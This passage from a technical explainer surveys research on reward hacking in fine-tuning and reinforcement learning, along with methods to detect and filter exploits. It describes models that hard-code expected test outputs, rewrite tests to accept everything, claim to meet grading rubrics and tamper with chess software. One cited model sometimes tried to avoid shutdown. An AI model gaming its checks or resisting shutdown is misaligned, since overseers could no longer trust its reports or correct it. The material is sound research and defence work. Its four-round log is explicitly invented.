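| Training | Give an opinion after the user has stated one | The user's opinion |
| Training | Answer a factual question from a user with a false belief | The false belief |
| Training | Answer a question about an event that the person asking did not see | What that person believes |
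| Training | Answer a question with the grader's points printed beside each option | The option with the most points |
| Test | Choose an action that affects other people | An unethical action that wins approval |
| Test | Choose an action that affects other people | An unethical action that earns the model a reward |
| Test | Choose between two programs when one of the three tests is faulty | A program that hard-codes the expected outputs |
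| Test | Sort a user's email, including a complaint about the model | Hiding the complaint |

Training ran for 15 rounds. In each round, the latest model wrote five responses per prompt, a script kept the highest-scoring one, and the model trained on 100 such responses from each of the four datasets.

With a pass/fail score, best-of-5 selects an exploit whenever at least one of the five responses contains one. If a model writes the exploit 20% of the time, the first round's training data will contain it for 67% of prompts. If the model then imitates that data perfectly, the second round's training data will contain it for 99.6%. Correct answers could not limit this share because they scored lower than the exploit on these prompts.

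The model wrote its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before each answer. The scratchpad was not scored, but the model was still trained on the reasoning that had led to each winning answer. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to label samples of this reasoning and found that, after training, it more often covered what the user believed and how the answer would be evaluated. Such reasoning applies to many tasks, which may explain why exploitation spread to new ones. But the scratchpad was not essential. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on exploits written by GPT-4 in a separate experiment, it exploited held-out tasks 35% of the time with a scratchpad and 25% without one.

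In another experiment, closer to ordinary RFT, the researchers sampled GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the opinion questions, kept 500 that agreed with the user, and fine-tuned the model on them. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy on 500 unfiltered answers. The model trained on filtered answers exploited the scoring rules more than the second copy on every dataset except the program and email tasks. Fine-tuning the model on selected samples of its own answers was therefore enough to spread the behaviour to some other tasks.

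The 2.6-fold increase is an average across tasks, and the increases ranged from 1 percentage point on the email task to 19 points on the program task. Some of the increase may come from fine-tuning in general, since training on honest answers also raised the exploit rate in most settings. The experiment also made exploitation unusually easy, because every training prompt rewarded it and the model only had to choose an exploit from a list. Later experiments have used free-form tasks and much smaller shares of exploits, although most trained the model on text written by another model.

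### Fine-tuning on demonstrated exploits

In 2025, a different group of researchers fine-tuned several models on 1,073 short dialogues. In each dialogue, a user sets a task and explains how they will grade it, and the response satisfies the grading method but does the task badly, for example by hard-coding the answers to a few unit tests. GPT-4o wrote the responses, and the researchers filtered out any that were harmful or dishonest.

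After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 tried to win at chess by tampering with the game software in 94% of attempts, without being told to cheat. Fine-tuning made it try exploits more often but did not make it better at them. When the prompt did tell it to cheat, it succeeded only 8% of the time, down from 27% before training. The model also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects and sometimes tried to avoid being shut down, although training on coding exploits alone did not have this wider effect.

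It is less clear what the models learned. The example responses scored well, but they also did whatever the grading instructions mentioned. When the instructions said the grader would punish a behaviour, the fine-tuned models were sometimes worse than the original model at avoiding it. Part of the apparent exploitation may therefore be a habit of doing whatever the grading instructions mention.

The effect also depends on the model. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research organization EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier provides the true reward. EleutherAI first used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to exploit slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between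 the flawed and secure verifiers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent exploits in that run were genuine attempts at the problem, with bugs that the flawed verifier had missed.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. The table gives the approximate share of test problems that two of the models exploited.

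| Model after fine-tuning | Told to look for exploits | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 35% | Below 5% |

The two models were equally able to find new exploits, but only GPT-OSS often used them without being told to. Fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. These results don't show that imitation is worse than reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuning data consisted of exploits for the models to copy, whereas models in the reinforcement learning runs had to find exploits themselves. EleutherAI also used different sizes of Qwen 3 for the two experiments.

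### A few exploits in the data before reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune a model before training it by reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small share of exploits in the first stage affects the second. In its number puzzle, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each exactly once. The model could edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test, so it could pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test to accept everything. The proxy reward was 1 if the test passed. The true reward checked the solution against the original puzzle and was not used in training.

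Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 190 of these, or 1.2%, were exploits. o4-mini had not been asked for exploits and tended to produce them when it could not find a solution. As with self-generated samples, filtering by outcome let in false positives from the hardest problems.

Without fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to exploit the test during GRPO. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six on the filtered solutions and repeated GRPO. All six still had an exploit rate close to zero when GRPO began, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended above 96%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

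As a control, Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from the fine-tuning data and repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The exploit rate stayed near zero throughout GRPO, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. The later increase was therefore caused by the small share of exploits in the data, not by fine-tuning itself.

In another experiment, they kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and replaced correct solutions until exploits made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the set. In all three small models tested, exploitation rose most slowly with the 5% set. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached about 80% with any of the three sets. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set and around 50% with the other two.

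Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was one of the two models that had learned to exploit without fine-tuning, and it had reached about 60% then, compared with 19% here. Training first on mostly correct solutions may have reduced exploitation, even though the data contained some exploits. Khalifa and colleagues did not test this directly, but it would fit the earlier analysis, in which an exploit is less likely to displace correct answers when they start out more common.

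Fine-tuning also affected which exploit the model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained only by reinforcement learning, always changed the target to a number it could reach.

The tendency carried over to HumanEval, where the models could see some of the tests. Among Qwen3-8B's programs that passed the visible tests, GPT-5-nano classified 3% as exploits after fine-tuning and 17% after GRPO, so checking the model after fine-tuning would have given little warning of the later increase. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% before any training to 41% after both stages. These percentages are approximate because GPT-5-nano's labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels.

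### Fine-tuning on answers written to satisfy a rubric

Imitation can also teach a model to claim that it has met the grading criteria. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied health and science questions, with a judge model marking the answers against a rubric. They compared two kinds of first training stage, both using a larger teacher model with access to the rubric.

In the first kind, the teacher wrote complete answers and the student was fine-tuned on them. In the second, *on-policy distillation*, the student wrote its own answer and learned, at each token, to match the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens. Wang and colleagues then trained both students with GRPO, using scores from the same judge, Qwen3-32B, as the reward.

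After training the model with GRPO for 600 steps on science questions, the researchers searched its responses for phrases that mentioned the rubric or claimed that the answer was correct or complete. They then had the judge re-grade the flagged responses, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone.

| First stage before GRPO | Responses flagged | Original score | Score after re-grading |
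|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

In one example, the judge gave full marks to a response that only described a derivation and claimed to meet the criteria. The other student's response, which gave actual formulas, scored 0.648.

Wang and colleagues prompted the teacher to write answers that would maximize its rubric score without mentioning the rubric. They suspect that some answers nevertheless contained claims of compliance, which the student copied and GRPO then reinforced. In a second version, they asked the teacher for a complete answer without telling it to maximize the score. The student instead learned to exploit the grader by writing outlines of what the reader should discuss. After 896 steps, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of its responses, and re-grading lowered the average score from 0.677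 to 0.362.

Other results suggest that the size of the effect depends on the model or on how exploitation is measured. GPT-4o-mini graded every response to held-out science questions under similar instructions to ignore unsupported claims. Students with 7 billion parameters scored 0.815 after fine-tuning and GRPO, and 0.829 after distillation and GRPO. They scored 0.651 after GRPO alone, so fine-tuning still helped. The comparison of flagged responses didn't include GRPO alone, so it can't show whether fine-tuning added the claims or distillation suppressed them.

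Selecting the teacher's best answers made little difference in a related test on health questions. The teacher wrote eight answers per question, and the student was fine-tuned on either the four with the highest scores or the four with the lowest. After 300 steps of GRPO, the two versions of the student had similar average scores. The test didn't measure exploits, but it gives no reason to think that filtering by a flawed judge would have helped.

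The study suggests that copying complete texts from a teacher carries a particular risk, because the student also learns any phrases that raise the judge's scores. It is not evidence against imitation in general, since on-policy distillation is also a form of imitation. Neither first stage trained the student on its own accepted samples.

### How imitation makes an exploit available for reinforcement

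Policy-gradient training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has produced it. Suppose a trainer samples 256 responses per step, and the policy writes a certain exploit once in a million responses. A run of 500 steps has a 12% chance of sampling it at least once. If the policy first learns to imitate a dataset in which 1.2% of the responses are exploits, it will produce about three per step.

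GRPO gives an accepted response the most weight on prompts where few other responses pass. In Khalifa and colleagues' data, the exploits came from puzzles that the teacher could not solve, so the student had examples of exploits in the situations where GRPO would reward them most. Once exploits are established, GRPO can make them dominant. In the digit-replacement experiment, they grew from 56% to 98% of accepted responses.

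A teacher can introduce an exploit that the student would almost never write, whereas the student's own accepted samples can only amplify one it already produces. The table shows how often the one-in-a-million exploit would appear after perfect imitation, assuming the verifier always accepts it and gives it the top score.

| Data for the first stage | Exploit rate afterwards | Exploits per 256 responses |
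|---|---|---|
| Own samples, filter that accepts half of them | 0.0002% | 0.0005 |
| Own samples, filter that accepts 1% of them | 0.01% | 0.03 |
| Own samples, three rounds of best-of-16 | 0.4% | 1 |
| Teacher's samples, 1.2% exploits | 1.2% | 3 |

One round of lenient filtering barely changes the risk, but repeated best-of-n selection can make the exploit almost as common as training on the teacher's data does. Self-generated data are more dangerous if the model already writes exploits fairly often, or if the accepted samples come from hard prompts where few samples without exploits pass.

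An exploit that is common enough to sample still may not spread. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a very small model on 64 multiplication problems. Each exploit was a specific wrong answer that the verifier accepted on some of the problems. The model first imitated data in which exploits made up 3% of the training target, after which they made up 12.8% of accepted answers.

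They then used policy-gradient training and calculated the average update exactly to remove sampling noise. When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, exploits fell to 2.5% of accepted answers. When the same wrong answer passed on every problem, exploits averaged 16.0%, with the ten runs ranging from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times higher, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

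The difference comes from shared parameters. When the verifier rejects a wrong answer on one problem, training lowers that answer's probability on other problems too. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems on which the verifier accepted the answer no longer mattered. In *Countdown-Code*, rewriting the test works on every puzzle, so no puzzle lowers the probability of that exploit. A developer who finds exploits in an accepted set should therefore worry more about one trick that works on many prompts than about the same number of unrelated mistakes.

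EleutherAI's model *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (2026) gives further evidence that the choice of training problems matters. EleutherAI trained Qwen3-8B on about 73,000 synthetic documents about exploiting verifiers, then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. When told to exploit the verifier, the resulting model succeeded in 2.1% of responses, compared with 0.9% for the original. Both models favoured the same three types of exploit. GRPO then produced near-total exploitation within tens of steps when the problem set had many opportunities for those types, but not when such opportunities were rare.

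The starting exploit rate also doesn't reliably predict how soon exploits take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming tasks with two known loopholes and measured the first step at which at least half of the responses were exploits. Some models with a higher starting rate took much longer to reach that step than models with a lower one. The timing also varied with the order of the prompts, the learning rate, the number of responses per prompt, and chance. Exploits took over sooner when more responses were drawn per prompt, as expected if the bottleneck is sampling a rare exploit. Ordering the prompts from easy to hard also made exploitation worse.

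### Rejection-sampled data between stages of reinforcement learning

Some developers combine imitation and reinforcement learning in the same pipeline. DeepSeek used rejection-sampled data between two stages of reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1 (2025). Wang and colleagues note that RubricHub (2026), a more recent open project, combines rejection-sampling fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on rubric scores. Khalifa and colleagues say it is common both to fine-tune before reinforcement learning and to filter synthetic data by outcome.

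When the samples come from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, the accepted set can include exploits that this training made common. Suppose exploits make up 0.1% of accepted responses before reinforcement learning and 20% after it. Filtering with the same verifier leaves them at 20% of the fine-tuning data. As in expert iteration, restarting from the base model would not remove them. The developer has to check the accepted set for exploits before fine-tuning, because they can't be detected from the last checkpoint's proxy reward.

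## Cleaning the accepted set and knowing when to stop

Fine-tuning on accepted samples gives a developer a chance to remove exploits before the model learns from them. The accepted set exists before training starts, so the developer can spend days reading it, grading it again or running new tests on it. Policy-gradient training uses each sample soon after drawing it, so any check has to run inside the training loop, often hundreds of times, and an exploit that someone notices at step 200 has already changed the policy.

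Storing the samples also helps when a developer finds a flaw in the verifier after one round of RFT. The developer can repair the verifier, rerun it on the same responses and fine-tune the base model again without drawing new samples.

Reading a random sample of the accepted set finds common exploits but can easily miss rare ones. If exploits make up 1.2% of the set, the share that was enough to cause trouble in *Countdown-Code*, reading 200 responses gives a 91% chance of seeing at least one. If they make up 0.1%, the chance is 18%. A large set therefore needs some automatic sorting.

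### Sorting responses by their gradients

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) introduced GRIFT, a sorting method for exploits that are hard to spot in the text. In one example, the prompt of a mathematics problem contains the right answer disguised as an ID number. The model writes plausible working that ends in that answer and never mentions the ID, but it gets the problem wrong when the ID is removed.

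GRIFT looks at how the model would change if it trained on a response. The hypothesis is that exploits and honest solutions push the parameters in different directions even when the texts look alike. The method has six steps:

1. It finds the five layers of the model that change its internal activations the most.
2. It adds a small set of trainable parameters to each of these layers and computes the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, with respect to those parameters only.
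3. It compresses the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a fixed random matrix and scales the result to length 1, so that only the direction matters. This is the response's *fingerprint*.
4. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, divides the fingerprints into two groups.
5. An expert reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and decides which group is cleaner. In the experiments, a strong language model took the expert's place, without knowing what the loophole was.
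6. Each response gets a score based on its distances from the two centres.

Wang and colleagues tested GRIFT on models that were learning to exploit three tasks during reinforcement learning. The mathematics and programming prompts contained a hidden answer. The third task, AR-LSAT, has multiple-choice logic questions that a model can get right by guessing. To find the true exploits in the first two tasks, the researchers used a *counterfactual test*, which replaces the hidden answer with a wrong one. A response counted as honest only if the model was right with both versions of the prompt. For AR-LSAT, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound.

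GRIFT detected shortcuts better than either a judge model that read the responses or TRACE, an earlier method that cuts the reasoning short at several points and makes the model answer immediately. If the model can already answer correctly after very little reasoning, it may have used a shortcut. GRIFT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 100% for a perfect detector, was about 80% on logic and programming, compared with about 60% for TRACE. The judge scored about 40% on logic and 10% on programming, but it was an older open model and a stronger one might do better.

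Wang and colleagues next used GRIFT to clean an accepted set. They stopped reinforcement learning before exploits took over, sampled responses from that checkpoint and kept those with correct final answers. They then fine-tuned on a subset chosen at random, by TRACE, or by GRIFT. The table gives accuracy on the true task.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
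| RFT, random subset | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| RFT, subset chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| RFT, subset chosen by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning continued with the loophole | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |

On programming, RFT with a random subset left the model worse than it started, although it helped slightly on the other two tasks. Ordinary RFT can therefore do harm once a policy has begun to exploit its verifier. On mathematics, continued reinforcement learning did much more damage than any form of RFT, but on programming the resulting model performed the same as the one trained with RFT on a random subset.

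GRIFT gave the best RFT result on every task. On mathematics, 88% of the responses it selected passed the counterfactual test, so about one in eight was still an exploit. For TRACE, 71% passed. The differences in final accuracy are small. GRIFT's lead over TRACE on mathematics is about nine of 440 test problems, and its gain over the starting checkpoint on programming is about ten of 271. Repeating the training could change these margins.

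GRIFT works only while honest responses are fairly common. On mathematics, its F1 score fell from 76% at step 10 to 16% at step 20, when more than 90% of responses were exploits. The score fell because k-means tends to form groups of similar size. GRIFT could also fail on samples from a base model that seldom exploits the verifier, because the two groups might reflect some unrelated difference, such as the topic of the problem. Wang and colleagues tested only models that had already learned to exploit the task.

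The model that labelled the groups also overestimated how clean they were. In the programming experiments, it labelled 94–100% of the examples in the cleaner group as honest, while the counterfactual test gave 55–59%. The model reliably picked the cleaner group, but a developer would need a separate check to learn how many exploits remain in it.

### Running stricter checks on stored samples

When a program can check answers to the task, a developer can instead make the verifier stricter and run it again on the accepted set. For code, this usually means adding tests. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added 430,215 correctness tests to a collection of competitive programming problems. They needed tests that reject wrong code because their reward also favoured speed, and a wrong program can be very fast.

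Chambon and colleagues first ran stored human solutions on the original tests to confirm which were correct. For each problem, a language model then wrote ten programs that generate inputs, and each program supplied 15 candidate tests. The researchers kept a test only if the human solutions agreed on its output. They also removed tests that caused too many timeouts or crashes, solutions that the new tests contradicted, and problems with few correct solutions or many false positives. This left 2,723 of the 12,275 problems.

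The human solutions matter because a new failure is ambiguous, as in Zhang's study of leaky tests. The program may be wrong, the test may be invalid, or the problem may have no clear answer.

A developer can control this risk by limiting how many known-correct solutions the added tests may reject. In the audit example, the policy solves one prompt 5% of the time, and 1,000 samples give 47.5 correct and 47.5 wrong acceptances. If the new tests reject 80% of the wrong programs and 2% of the correct ones, the accepted set contains 46.6 correct and 9.5 wrong programs, which raises the correct share from 50% to 83%. The limit has to apply to the new tests as a group, because 100 tests that each wrongly reject a different 1% of correct programs would together reject all of them.

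Another approach is to check the same response on a different version of the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains and has to write a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. A good rule might be "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". An exploit lists the answers, such as "train0 is eastbound". An ordinary verifier accepts both, because both label every train in the puzzle correctly.

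Their method, *isomorphic perturbation testing*, renames the trains and cars but keeps their colours and other properties. The rule about red cars still works on the renamed puzzle, while the list fails because train0 no longer exists. The test needs neither a new response nor access to the model.

The share of the ordinary verifier's accepted answers that were exploits varied widely between models. On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 solved 50% without exploits and used one exploit. GPT-5 mini, at its highest reasoning effort, solved 44% and used 59 exploits, which made up about 35% of its accepted answers. GPT-5 nano solved 3% and used 184 exploits, about 96% of its accepted answers. Training on GPT-5 nano's accepted answers to these puzzles would teach almost nothing but the exploit, and one pass of the renaming test would remove those exploits.

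Models trained without reinforcement learning with a verifier never used the exploit. This is consistent with such training causing it, but comparing the models provides only weak evidence. Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models trained this way didn't use the exploit either. They also ran a controlled experiment, training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the renaming verifier. With the ordinary verifier, the ordinary and renamed scores diverged after about 250 steps and ended about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. The two scores stayed close throughout training with the renaming verifier.

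Renaming can test a stored response only if the response can be applied to a new case, as a rule or a program can. A program that prints the expected outputs will also fail on fresh inputs. A bare number can't be tested this way. To find out whether the pen problem's "12 − 4 = 8" reflects sound reasoning, a developer has to change the price and sample the model again. This tests how the policy tends to answer that prompt more than it tests the stored response.

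### What filtering leaves behind

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can still learn exploits from the samples that a detector fails to flag. Suppose an accepted set has 800 honest responses and 200 exploits, and the detector removes 180 of the exploits and nothing else. The remaining 20 exploits make up 2.4% of the training data. As with the verifier's own errors, further rounds of filtering reduce that share if the detector missed those 20 by chance, but not if they are all of one kind that it never flags.

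Training on data with no exploits can make a model exploit more. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini on programming problems. Each prompt listed some test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. When instructed to pass the tests even if this required special cases, the model special-cased the wrong test in 28% of its responses.

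The researchers drew ten responses per problem with this instruction, kept only honest ones, and checked them with a judge model and by hand. They then fine-tuned the model on these responses, with and without the instruction in the training prompts. The model exploited new problems less often when the prompts kept the instruction, but more often than before training when they left it out, even though every program it had learned from was honest.

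This is probably because the model also learned from the reasoning before each program. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. Because the instruction was missing from the prompt, training taught the model to think about passing tests without being asked. The researchers did not train on the programs alone, which would have tested this explanation most directly.

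The experiment used only 146 training examples. According to the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* on LessWrong, the effect also depended on the starting model. Leaving out the instruction raised the exploit rate of GPT-4o but lowered it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which exploited often to begin with. For every model, however, the rate ended higher than when the instruction was kept. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models exploit their graders.

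The safe practice for RFT is to train on the same prompt that produced the samples. STaR's rationalization departs from this by deleting the hint after the model has used it. A developer who has to change the prompt should check the final answer and also check the reasoning for signs of the deleted text.

### Measuring exploitation from round to round

Filtering is incomplete, so a developer also needs to monitor the trained model. The verifier's scores are not enough for this, and Moya and colleagues showed that also recording the policy's parameters and gradients doesn't help. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, a reward for correct formatting rose 4.7-fold in one experiment while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Simple statistics about the responses can mislead too. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model that learned to cite too many features. Its number of citations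 rose early in training, but the length of its responses stayed normal.

The direct solution is to grade each new model's answers to a fixed set of held-out prompts, using a stronger verifier that is not used in training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this for medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) to decide which rubric criteria each response met. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models from different companies graded the model's answers to the same 300 prompts.

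Their *exploitation rate* covers only what the policy has just learned to get credit for. For criterion $k$ on prompt $i$, let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 if the training judge gives credit at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one, and let $J_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three panel members refuse credit. With $w_{i,k}$ as the criterion's weight in the rubric, the rate is

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}.$$

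If the policy newly earns credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. Leaving out older credits makes a change visible sooner, because the many criteria the policy already met don't dilute it. Requiring a unanimous panel makes the estimate conservative.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. With the stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

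The trend in the share of new credits that are wrong is more informative than the share at any one checkpoint. Before training, false credits made up about 10% of the weak judge's verdicts on medical questions, yet 39% of the first new credits were wrong. Some of that difference may come from chance, because a criterion counts as newly credited if it failed at one checkpoint and passed by luck at the next.

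The measure also doesn't detect when a model replaces a correct answer with an exploit on a prompt where it was already accepted, because the rate changes only when something is newly accepted. This could matter late in training, when the verifier accepts nearly everything and exploits can become more common only by replacing correct answers. A developer should also track true accuracy.

A stronger verifier that uses the same criteria will still miss whatever those criteria omit. Even when Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the stronger judge, panel members using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but the judges rated them lower for factual accuracy, relevance and concision.

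Grading with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a script measures how much less likely the policy is to produce the same answers without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers unaided. Its correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four runs, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. The gap can help decide when to run the full check, but it requires a rubric, and the evidence for it comes only from these runs.

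### Reading a four-round log

The following log is invented. A developer runs four rounds of expert iteration and tests each model on the same 300 held-out prompts, with one response per prompt. The ordinary verifier accepts or rejects each response, and a stronger one checks whether it is correct. For simplicity, the ordinary verifier never rejects a correct response.

| Round | Accepted | Correct | Newly accepted | Newly accepted but wrong |
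|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120 (40%) | 108 (36%) | – | – |
| 1 | 159 (53%) | 141 (47%) | 51 | 9 (18%) |
| 2 | 186 (62%) | 156 (52%) | 40 | 14 (35%) |
| 3 | 216 (72%) | 147 (49%) | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| 4 | 246 (82%) | 126 (42%) | 40 | 32 (80%) |

The developer should keep the model from round 2, although judging by acceptance alone would favor the model from round 4. The round 4 model is correct on 30 fewer prompts, and nearly half of its accepted responses are wrong.

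The decision is less obvious after round 3. True accuracy has fallen by three points, which could easily be chance with 300 prompts. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise from 35% to 62% in the share of newly accepted responses that are wrong. A reasonable stopping rule is to pause when true accuracy fails to improve and this share has clearly risen, then read the newly accepted wrong responses before starting another round. Here there are 26, which take an afternoon at most to read.

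A high wrong share alone is not a reason to stop. If a model gains 16 correct responses and 26 wrong ones without losing any correct answers, its true accuracy still rises. True accuracy fell in round 3 because the model also lost 25 correct answers. The verifier now rejects the response on 10 of those prompts, and on the other 15 it accepts a wrong response in place of a correct one. The newly accepted column doesn't include those 15.

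The remedy depends on what the log and the wrong responses have in common.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rises, accuracy falls, and the wrong responses share a trick | An exploit is spreading between prompts | Repair the verifier and grade the stored samples again |
| The wrong responses come from one type of prompt | Faulty tests or answer keys | Repair or drop those prompts |
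| Accuracy still rises, but unrelated mistakes pass on hard prompts | Ordinary false positives | Add tests, and drop prompts with suspiciously few acceptances |
| Accuracy rises while acceptance stays level | The verifier rejects new forms of correct answer | Fix the false negatives |
| Acceptance and accuracy both fall | Overfitting or loss of earlier skills | Train for fewer steps, or restart from the base model |
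| Acceptance and accuracy both level off | The accepted samples have little left to teach | Stop, or find prompts that the model sometimes fails |

Suppose most of the 26 responses use the same trick. The developer uses a repaired verifier to remove the exploits from the samples that the round 2 model wrote for training, then runs round 3 again. Restarting from an earlier model without removing the exploits would repeat the problem.

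The round with the highest measured accuracy was probably helped by some luck, so its true accuracy is likely slightly lower than measured. Before deploying the model, the developer can test it on a second set of prompts not used to choose the round. It also helps to read a few dozen of the model's accepted responses, since the stronger verifier can also have flaws.
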